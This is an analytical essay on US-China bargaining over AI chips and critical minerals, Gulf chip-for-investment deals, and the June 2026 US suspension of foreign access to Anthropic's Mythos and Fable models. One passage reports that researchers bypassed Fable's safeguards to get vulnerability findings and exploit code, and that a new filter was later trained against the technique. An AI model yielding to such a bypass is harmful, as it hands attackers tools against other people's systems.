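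Trump and Xi Jinping settled the dispute in Busan on 30 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists what each side agreed to do and doesn't mention AI chips. China would suspend its October controls, license exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and drop its investigations of American chip companies. It would also restrict chemicals used to make fentanyl and buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans in each of the next three years. The United States would cut its fentanyl-related tariffs by ten percentage points and keep other tariff increases on hold. It would also suspend the Affiliates Rule and measures against China's shipping industry for a year.

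According to *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, a law firm's account, the United States paused its Affiliates Rule "in return for" China delaying its October controls. This is the clearest exchange of one export control for another in the dispute. Both sets of controls were only weeks old, so each government mainly regained the position it had held in early September.

Governments are tempted to announce new restrictions because they can then collect concessions for not enforcing them, but the other side can do the same. Chinese experts quoted in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) later urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage, although Beijing's own October controls had worked well as leverage.

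China suspended only one clause of its December 2024 notice, for a year, although the White House described China's new licences as the "de facto removal" of controls imposed since 2023. The clause banning sales to American military users stayed in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

### Chips that China was slow to buy

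On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 per cent of the sales. He did not name a Chinese concession in return.

In January a rule in the Federal Register (2026) required BIS to review such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. A seller had to show that American customers would not have to wait longer for chips, and that shipments to China would not exceed half of those to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory also had to test samples before export. Because Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips had to enter the United States for testing, and a new 25 per cent tariff on their entry gave the government a convenient way to collect its share.

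Few H200 chips reached China. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent then received about 10,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China was issuing its own import licences one case at a time. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. In mid-November Nvidia stopped all AI chip sales to China despite US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

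Beijing had reacted similarly to the H20. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks, and officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. China had complained for years about being denied American chips, but it had good reasons to discourage these purchases. Washington had banned the H20 and allowed it again within about three months, so a later American government could have threatened to cut off supplies to a Chinese company that built its systems around Nvidia's products. Lutnick had also said openly that the aim was to make the Chinese dependent on American technology.

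China also wanted to protect its own chipmakers. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that American controls convinced Chinese officials and companies that they had to become self-sufficient, and that Huawei gained most from the lack of foreign competition. Beijing may also have shown little interest in buying because it hoped for a better offer. Public evidence does not establish how much each motive mattered.

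Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips abroad. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) cites a newspaper investigation into Aivres, the Californian subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres shipped more than $3 billion worth of computers with Nvidia's most advanced chips to Southeast Asia. The computers served customers including ByteDance and Alibaba. With that access, ByteDance had less need for H200 chips in China.

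This weakens the case for selling chips to China to gain leverage. Dependence gives the seller leverage only if the buyer accepts it, and Beijing has tried to avoid it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* associates the case for selling with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who may be right in arguing that tighter controls would speed up China's search for substitutes.

### The summits of 2026

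Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The trade results they announced had little to do with AI. In May China promised to buy Boeing aircraft. In September the two governments extended their trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 November 2026, to 10 January 2027. They also agreed to lower tariffs on some of each other's goods, according to Law360's *US, China Agree To Trade Truce Extension, Greer Says*. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reported Bessent's view that China was keeping its promise on soybeans but falling short on other farm products. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the leaders also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety.

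These terms rested on an unwritten understanding between the two governments. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) described it as an American promise to hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. American officials were already complaining that magnets were arriving too slowly.

Both sides carried out the extension in early November. The United States kept the Affiliates Rule on hold until 10 January, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reported that on 9 November China added two months to its own suspensions of tariffs, port fees and restrictions on more than two dozen American organisations.

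### The November rule and China's reply

A week later Washington imposed its most important new restriction on Chinese AI since Trump's return to office. The rule took effect on 19 November, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s.
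- Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, with an exception for American companies operating there.
- Chip foundries, the factories that make chips for other firms, have fewer ways to show that a Chinese customer's design is not a restricted AI chip.

The rule still lets Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres in the United States, and use computing power abroad for systems that recommend content. Even so, it threatened a large part of China's supply. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027.

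Who wrote the rule mattered for the bargaining. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes an expert who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the trade talks with China, so Beijing could hardly dismiss the rule as the work of officials unaware of the truce. But it could still hope that Trump would overrule the Treasury and the Council. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that different American agencies had "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted.

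China's foreign ministry said the rule went against what the two sides had agreed, and the commerce ministry warned of countermeasures. One easy countermeasure would have been to restore China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony by letting its suspension expire as scheduled on 27 November.

Xi instead gave Trump a very warm welcome in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. The talks left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thought Beijing blamed the new curbs on divisions within the administration and saw Trump as its best chance of stopping more (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted seven more companies in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, which was under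 investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

The next day China extended its suspension of some mineral export controls. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gave the new period as 28 November to 27 January 2027. The United States made no matching concession on chips. Trump had publicly supported Huang, who favours selling to China. A former CIA official thought this had reassured Beijing, but that China had probably planned the extension earlier. Xi also has a domestic reason to avoid a fight, because a Communist Party congress in 2027 will decide whether he gets a fourth term.

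The timing may help China too. Foreign data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February, to get a licence. China's minerals pause ends three weeks before that deadline. Beijing can therefore see how many licences Washington grants and, if it thinks there are too few, restore its minerals ban before existing services have to stop. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University called this keeping a "re-escalation switch".

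The leaders will probably discuss it in person first. On 5 December Trump said that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that American officials had planned the summit partly as a setting for such a meeting. An American investigation into excess Chinese manufacturing is also due to finish by the end of the year and could bring new tariffs.

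### Did minerals beat chips?

Many observers concluded from the events of 2025 that China had the stronger bargaining position. Its rare-earth controls threatened to stop American factories within weeks. Washington lowered tariffs, allowed sales of software and H20 chips again, and suspended the Affiliates Rule, each time after pressure over minerals.

Minerals were only one source of pressure on the United States. The April tariffs had also alarmed financial markets and American retailers, and Nvidia wanted its Chinese customers back. China got recent measures reversed, but the core controls of October 2022 survived every round, and China still could not buy Nvidia's newest chips or the most advanced chipmaking equipment. Fear of losing gallium did not stop the United States from introducing a major new control in November 2026, less than two weeks before China's ban could return.

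Another explanation is that China agreed to the truce in exchange for access to American chips. The White House might have privately promised to let China have better chips, and the H200 announcement came less than six weeks after Busan. But there is little evidence for this. The published terms do not include chip sales, and China then restricted imports of the chip it had supposedly bargained for. Beijing may have cared more about renting chips abroad or stopping further controls, neither of which would show up in H200 sales, and it objected when Washington restricted rentals. An American promise not to add controls therefore fits the evidence better than a promise to sell chips.

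The idea that the two countries deter each other explains more. Each can badly hurt the other's industries, and since Busan each has repeatedly postponed doing so. On this account, the extensions are short because neither government trusts the other enough to give up its threat permanently.

The November rule is the main difficulty for the view that a serious Chinese threat of retaliation restrained the United States, because Washington imposed the rule anyway and China did not retaliate. Perhaps the balance between them prevents only the largest moves. Washington left some ways for Chinese firms to rent chips and gave existing data centres time to apply for licences, while Beijing kept the power to restore its ban. It is also possible that China was never going to retaliate before its leadership congress, in which case American restraint before November achieved less than Washington thought.

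The United States' promise to avoid new restrictions protected the minerals supply, but it also weakened the chip controls meant to slow China, because Chinese companies kept expanding their use of foreign data centres. CEPA's *US Chips and China* describes a similar conflict between a White House that thinks it can only shape China's technological rise and a Congress that still thinks it can deny China the technology. Rhodium Group expects a muddled policy somewhere between trading the controls and enforcing them fully, and warns that China would keep pursuing self-reliance in the meantime.

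### Which concessions came from AI?

A concession can be connected with AI because a government relaxed a control on AI technology, or because it gave up something else in order to get such a control relaxed. Most of the known examples are American concessions:

| Concession | Who made it | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of chip-design software allowed again, July 2025 | United States | Strong: part of the exchange for rare-earth licences |
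| H20 sales allowed again, July 2025 | United States | Strong: officials tied it to magnets, though Nvidia also lobbied for it |
| Affiliates Rule suspended, November 2025 | United States | Partial: the rule covers many goods besides chips |
| October 2025 rare-earth controls suspended | China | Partial: exchanged for the Affiliates Rule, under threat of tariffs |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony suspended, November 2025 | China | Partial: chip controls had provoked the ban, but the United States kept them |
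| H200 sales allowed, January 2026 | United States | Direct, but with no known Chinese concession in return |
| Minerals pause extended, November 2026 | China | Unclear: no American concession on chips accompanied it |
| Soybean and aircraft purchases, and action on fentanyl | China | None documented |
| Tariff cuts, 2025 and 2026 | Both | None documented; rare earths influenced the American cuts |

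China's two partial concessions were to suspend the gallium ban and the October controls, both of which it had introduced in response to American restrictions. The United States therefore got back supplies that it would probably not have lost without the chip controls and the Affiliates Rule. No public record shows China changing its policy on Taiwan, its armed forces or its industrial subsidies in order to get American AI chips.

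The controls may have had some influence that would not appear in a list of concessions. China might have used its minerals more aggressively if it had not feared losing rented computing power or chipmaking equipment, just as some states give way to a nuclear power before it threatens them. But American officials rarely offered to lift the main controls in return for anything specific, so there has been little chance to find out what China would have conceded.

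## What has the United States gained by offering or withholding AI from partners?

American officials have been much more willing to ask for concessions in exchange for AI from friendly countries than from China. The clearest concession they have won came from G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which reportedly gave up Chinese investments and equipment to get American technology. Gulf governments have also promised to invest enormous sums in the United States, although some of that money might have come anyway. In June 2026 Washington cut off foreigners' access to two leading models, but it made no known demand of any foreign government. The only party known to have given anything up was the American company that built the models.

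### Three strategies for sharing AI

Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment distinguished strategies of control, diffusion and leverage, based on dozens of interviews with officials, executives and academics in the United States, the Gulf and India in late 2024.

For supporters of control, the trusted allies would include the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) and allies that matter to the supply chain, such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, but not India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey or the UAE. Their case is strongest if AI improves very fast, because even a short lead would be worth protecting if a model could soon help design weapons or break into networks. The fear that host countries would steal from data centres has a precedent, since Saudi agents stole information from inside Twitter in 2014 and 2015. Supporters also think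 a race between two countries leaves more time for safety testing than a race among five.

Supporters of diffusion expect AI to change economies slowly, as electricity did. They think the country whose technology everyone uses will win, and that early sales matter because customers who have built on one company's cloud find it expensive to move. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain restricted exports of textile machinery to protect its lead. Supporters of diffusion say this mostly shrank the market for British manufacturers and helped their competitors abroad.

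Supporters of leverage, who would bargain country by country, also want to move quickly because they expect America's advantage to shrink as China makes more chips. But Washington has to judge correctly how badly a partner needs the technology. Asking for too little gives away something valuable for a minor favour, while asking for too much may lead the partner to buy from China. Negotiations also take months. And setting a quota for every country shows each government how much Washington trusts it compared with its neighbours, so one person in the industry called the system a "trustometer".

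Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. This objection applies more strongly to using chips as leverage over a rival, which will accept smuggled ones, than over a friendly government that wants a large data centre with a guarantee and regular servicing.

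### What to ask for in return

Some advocates of leverage would use it only to make AI itself safer. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI proposed one version, "Chips for Peace", in 2024. It borrows from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and work together to stop outsiders from undercutting them.

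O'Keefe and Lennart Heim, then an analyst at RAND, proposed using export licences and computing deals to spread such rules. According to the Carnegie analysts, a country that wanted American chips or model weights might have to report AI incidents, protect the weights against theft, and set up a national institute to test models. Its data centres might have to check who their customers are, and a register could track where each advanced chip ends up. The proposals cover only the largest computing systems, and O'Keefe wants the rules to be "narrowly tailored to prevent global catastrophic risks from frontier AI".

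Such requests have a good chance of success because the partner gives up little by agreeing. A government that has spent billions on a data centre already wants to protect it from thieves. Inspectors can also check compliance with several of the requests by counting chips and testing locks. The nuclear precedent suggests that it is harder to control how a partner later uses the technology. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Inspectors can at least weigh nuclear fuel, but the same AI chips can be used to train a medical model or to help plan a cyberattack, so counting them does not show how they are used.

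Others would ask for much more. The Carnegie analysts listed possible demands that included dropping Huawei, ending joint military exercises with China, narrowing a trade imbalance, voting with the United States at the United Nations, allowing American forces to use a base, and no longer arming one side in a civil war. These are worth more to Washington but are harder for the partner to accept. They also vary in how easily anyone can check them, from United Nations votes, which are public, to "distance from China," which has no clear definition.

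American governments have mostly asked for something in between:

| Arrangement | What the United States offered | What it wanted from the partner | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Approval of the partnership and licences for equipment | Removal of Chinese technology; security rules | The investment, but the removal only through reports |
| Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | Larger chip quotas | Security standards and export rules close to America's | The full terms, though they never fully took effect |
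| UAE agreement, May 2025 | Up to 500,000 advanced chips a year | Matching investment; safeguards against diversion | Some licences and deliveries, but not how much of the investment is new |
| Saudi approval, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 advanced chips | Security and reporting | The approval, but not compliance |
| American AI Exports Program, 2025 | Government help with buying complete American AI systems | Mainly that customers buy them | Sales that companies announce |
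| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | A place in American-led cooperation on supply chains | Cooperation on chips and minerals | Signatures, but not much about changes in policy |

### How G42 gave up Huawei

The UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company. G42's close ties to Chinese firms worried American officials. In December 2023 its chief executive told the Financial Times that G42 could not work with both sides and would move away from Chinese hardware. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in the company (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*). The Biden administration approved the partnership, which reportedly came with security rules.

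According to the Carnegie Endowment, G42 had reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment before the licences arrived. The evidence for this is mostly press reports and G42's own statements. Still, the company seems to have made a real change, and sooner than it would have without the prospect of American chips and capital.

The demand was well suited to the offer because it was specific, the company could meet it alone, and other equipment could replace Huawei's. A bigger request to the same country had failed shortly before. The United States had agreed to sell the UAE 50 F-35 fighter jets, but wanted restrictions on their use and was worried about Huawei's role in the national phone network. The UAE suspended those talks in December 2021. Replacing a country's phone network costs far more than replacing one company's servers, so the two results do not show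 that offering AI chips gives the United States more leverage than offering fighter jets.

Washington then weakened its offer by delivering slowly. Microsoft complained repeatedly about long waits for licences to ship components while the two governments negotiated. Emirati sources told the Carnegie analysts that Chinese officials were citing the delays as proof that the Americans were arrogant and unreliable. Another government could reasonably conclude that it should ask for the chips to be delivered before it makes any concessions.

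### A price list for the whole world

In its last days the Biden administration replaced this case-by-case bargaining with a general rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes its three tiers. Eighteen close allies would have had preferential access to American AI chips. Countries under an arms embargo, including China and Russia, would have had almost none. All other countries would have faced limits on the computing power they could import. The rule also controlled, for the first time, the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

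The framework let middle-tier countries import more advanced chips if they met American conditions. The ordinary quota allowed each country the equivalent of about 50,000 chips. A government could double that by signing an agreement if its export controls, energy plans and technology security matched American goals. Individual companies could get more if they met American security standards. Unlike the terms of the G42 deal, these were public, so a government could calculate what it would gain before deciding whether to comply.

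But the tiers offended governments that considered themselves close allies. Poland and Portugal, both members of NATO, were placed in the middle tier with more than a hundred other countries. In May 2025, before the rule's main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No country is known to have changed its laws because of the rule, which did not last long enough to test whether any would have.

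### The Gulf agreements

The same month, Trump visited the Gulf and negotiated with individual governments instead. The UAE had already pledged in March to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). In May the two governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that the UAE could buy up to 500,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. Each side was to match the other's investment dollar for dollar. The White House also announced that the UAE would bring its national security rules closer to America's and guard against chips being passed on to others.

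Under these terms, the UAE could get ten times as many chips in one year as the Diffusion Framework's ordinary quota would have allowed in total. In return, the United States got a promise of money rather than a change in foreign policy.

Washington released the chips in stages. In October 2025 it approved exports worth several billion dollars, but only after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a similar amount in the United States, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that the licences went to American customers with projects in the UAE, such as Oracle. G42 received no licences in that round. On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, as announced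 in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes this step as part of a broader "Compute Diplomacy". Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, but the public cannot check whether they do.

Thirty-five thousand chips is about a third of G42's one-fifth share for a full year. Holding back the rest gave Washington leverage if the money or the security measures fell short. The UAE's ambassador did not confirm the first delivery of advanced Nvidia chips until May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

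The $1.4 trillion is the most impressive figure in the agreement and the hardest to interpret. Spread over ten years, it is $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual output. Abu Dhabi's state funds had invested heavily in the United States long before anyone offered them chips, and one of them, MGX, had joined OpenAI's American data centre project in January 2025. The chips' effect on the total is unknown because nobody has published a credible estimate of how much the UAE would have invested without them.

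Investment is also a cheap concession, because the investor owns what it buys. If an Emirati fund moves $10 billion from Europe to the United States and earns 5 per cent a year instead of 6, the concession costs it $100 million a year, although the announced figure is $10 billion. This helps explain why Gulf governments offer investment so readily, and it means the announced sum overstates what American leverage achieved.

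The Carnegie analysts thought in 2024 that Trump might use chips to help persuade Saudi Arabia to establish normal relations with Israel. They also warned that he might not bargain very hard with Gulf leaders he knew well. Saudi Arabia had not established normal relations with Israel when Humain received its approval in November. The Saudi government may have refused, or Washington may not have made this a condition.

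### Selling the whole package

In July 2025 the administration committed itself more openly to spreading American AI abroad. Its AI Action Plan called for making American AI the world's "gold standard", and an executive order that month created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, and the government helps with financing and diplomacy. The program doesn't require political concessions from foreign governments. The United States would gain customers, and perhaps leverage later if those customers came to depend on what they had bought. Foreign governments can see this too, so the program depends on their trusting the United States not to abuse their dependence. At a summit in India in February 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, tried to reassure them by offering to help other countries achieve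 strategic autonomy.

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, covers the AI supply chain from minerals to chips. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) reports that its declaration had brought together 24 governments by July 2026. They promised to cooperate on secure supply chains, and the declaration mentions partnerships on "strategic stacks", or combinations of AI technology. Although anyone can verify that a government has signed, it is hard to tell whether it has broken a promise to cooperate. Japan and South Korea, which joined at the start, make materials and memory chips that American companies need, so the United States was asking for help as well as offering it.

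### How Europe got access to Mythos and lost it

The dispute of June 2026 began when Europe could not get access to Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. In April, Anthropic had given the model to a small group of mostly American companies and agencies so that they could repair their own systems first, an effort it called Project Glasswing. European banks and regulators worried that attackers would soon have similar tools and that they themselves had no way to prepare.

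Schaefer (2026) reported on 12 May in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the European Commission had been seeking access for weeks and had met with the company four or five times. The White House opposed wider access on security grounds. Anthropic may also have had its own reasons, since a Cambridge researcher told Schaefer that Britain's AI Security Institute had a proven record while the European Union's AI Office was still untested. Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the Commission, so Europe still had access to an advanced tool.

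Anthropic then widened access, letting organisations in more than 15 countries scan their systems with Mythos, according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. In early June it also offered access to the EU, as Chatham House noted. On 9 June it released a new version, Mythos 5, to a few trusted partners. The public got Fable 5, which used the same underlying model but had much stronger safeguards against misuse.

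### The order of 12 June

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, while its older models kept working.

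Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards, prompting it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the flaw grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An official also said the government had first tried to get the company to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic considered the problem minor. It later tested weaker models, including some from competitors, and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities.

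In his letter, Lutnick gave a broader reason, warning that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found some basis for this concern in public information about the models. But requiring a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose, had no precedent.

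The United States had not previously treated the use of a running AI model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if the underlying technology was not transferred. A bill to extend the department's authority to remote access was still before Congress. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Foreign governments therefore learned that the United States was willing to cut off access to a model, but not whether American courts would let it do so again.

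### "Trusted partners" at the G7

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Several delegations raised access to the models with Lutnick at the opening dinner. They discussed letting "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use the most advanced American AI. Sources quoted by The National (2026) presented the idea as a way to stop China from catching up.

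President Emmanuel Macron tried to persuade Washington that the cutoff was bad for American business, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Newsday (2026), though he was glad that American officials now took the dangers of frontier models seriously. He also promised more money for French AI companies in case cooperation failed. Politicians in Paris who agree on little else treated the episode as proof that France depended too much on the United States.

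The European Commission objected to being treated like everyone else. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was more conciliatory. She praised American efforts to make companies introduce powerful models responsibly and pointed out that a weakness in European banks could harm American ones because the two financial systems were connected.

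The summit ended with a promise of closer coordination and a study of AI's effects on finance, productivity and jobs, but no published agreement on access. The allies had made a request, and the United States had not publicly asked for anything in return. If Washington had meant to bargain, this would have been an obvious time to seek a concession, such as changes to the EU's rules for technology companies, which the administration disliked.

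### How the restrictions ended

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. His letter did not mention Fable. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners approved by the government, so officials were influencing who could use a second company's models. Semafor also reported American concern that Mythos had gone to a partner too close to China, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company. If Washington ever sets conditions for "trusted partners", distance from China will probably be one of them.

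The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on the release of future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models and significant computing power for testing them.

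Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement "a fragile truce". Foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with officials.

That day Regnier said the Commission wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic and was using GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. He also said that Europe's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", a remark quoted in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. In Abu Dhabi, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, said trusted partners should help set the standards for controlling such technology "rather than having something that gets imposed". The UAE had more reason than most to complain, because it had pledged money and accepted American conditions for chips, yet the order still treated its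 citizens like any other foreigners.

### Was the cutoff a bargaining move?

Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, makes a strong case that the order targeted a product officials considered unsafe, although many Europeans described it as a "kill switch" aimed at them. The government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for all users, and it seemed content when Americans lost them too. Christakis argues that the order singled out foreigners because officials used export control law, which applies to foreigners and was the quickest tool available. Of the alternatives, emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, while the Defense Production Act is meant for directing production rather than recalling software.

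Critics accept that the order may have been meant to improve security but doubt that it did. It applied by nationality rather than risk, so it covered a French hospital's security team but not an American criminal. A former US official called it absurd to let advanced chips go to China while barring Canadians from a model. Some saw the order as a vendetta against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order. None of these explanations involves a demand on a foreign government either.

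The concessions the order produced came from Anthropic. The company changed its product, gave officials more influence over future releases and offered them computing power, because each day without its best models lost it money and hurt its reputation. As far as the public record shows, a foreign ministry could not have ended the cutoff by conceding anything. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a cutoff can change another state's policy.

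One possible exception is that the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in the last week of June, while the controls on Fable were still in force. They could have joined to be treated as partners, but the EU was already preparing to join before the order, and no report links its signature to the return of the models.

The cutoff was also too limited to show how much pressure a longer one could exert. It lasted 18 days, and the two models had been on the market for only three days when it began. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that some businesses had already built them into their work and had to stop in the middle of tasks, but few could have become dependent on them so quickly. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models or its competitors' models. An order requiring every American developer to cut off models that tax offices and hospitals had used for years would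 do far more harm.

The United States may have made its threat to withhold AI more believable. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) quotes Stefanie Kam, a security scholar in Singapore, who expected Washington to treat AI exports as strategic leverage against Beijing. But allies that had done nothing to provoke the order also lost access, so they have reason to think good behaviour won't protect them.

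These two effects may cancel out. In the earlier example, a country that would lose 50 from a cutoff estimated the chance of a cutoff at 0.6 if it refused a demand and 0.1 if it complied. Suppose the events of June raise these to 0.8 and 0.3. The gap is still 0.5, so the country is no more willing to concede than before. But its expected loss even if it complies has risen from 5 to 15, so it should now be willing to spend up to 10 more on an arrangement that would make it immune to a cutoff.

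Lawfare reported that competitors were promoting alternatives within days of the order. The Chinese company Z.ai was marketing a model that any business could download and run on its own hardware, and Japan's Sakana promised frontier capability without the risk of export controls. CEPA thinks the United States will find it hard to persuade customers again that it is a reliable supplier.

Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, compares the episode with Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance that year. President Obama tried to calm the public by saying that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed non-citizens. The government later declassified documents and adopted new safeguards for foreigners, yet European courts twice struck down agreements on transferring data to the United States. The administration could repair some of the damage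 from June by publishing the grounds on which it would cut off a model and how much notice allies would get. That would make its assurances more believable, but could prevent it from acting as quickly as it did on 12 June.

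## How quickly does leverage from AI wear away?

Leverage from AI models can fade within months, while leverage from advanced chips should last for years. In both cases, the leverage depends on how long the other side would have to manage without the technology. Suppose a country would lose 20 units of value a year without access and needs three years to build a replacement. It should give up no more than 60 units to avoid a cut-off. After a year of building, two years of work remain, and the limit falls to 40.

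### Getting around chip controls

China cannot yet make nearly enough chips to replace American ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The share could be around 1 per cent by 2028 if China cannot buy foreign memory chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar figure, 2 per cent in 2027, even after assuming that Huawei would make four million AI chips that year. Huawei is improving, but so is Nvidia. Huawei plans to release its next training chip in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Its most ambitious idea, stacking layers of circuits, will first reach its AI chips in 2030, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship something similar two years earlier.

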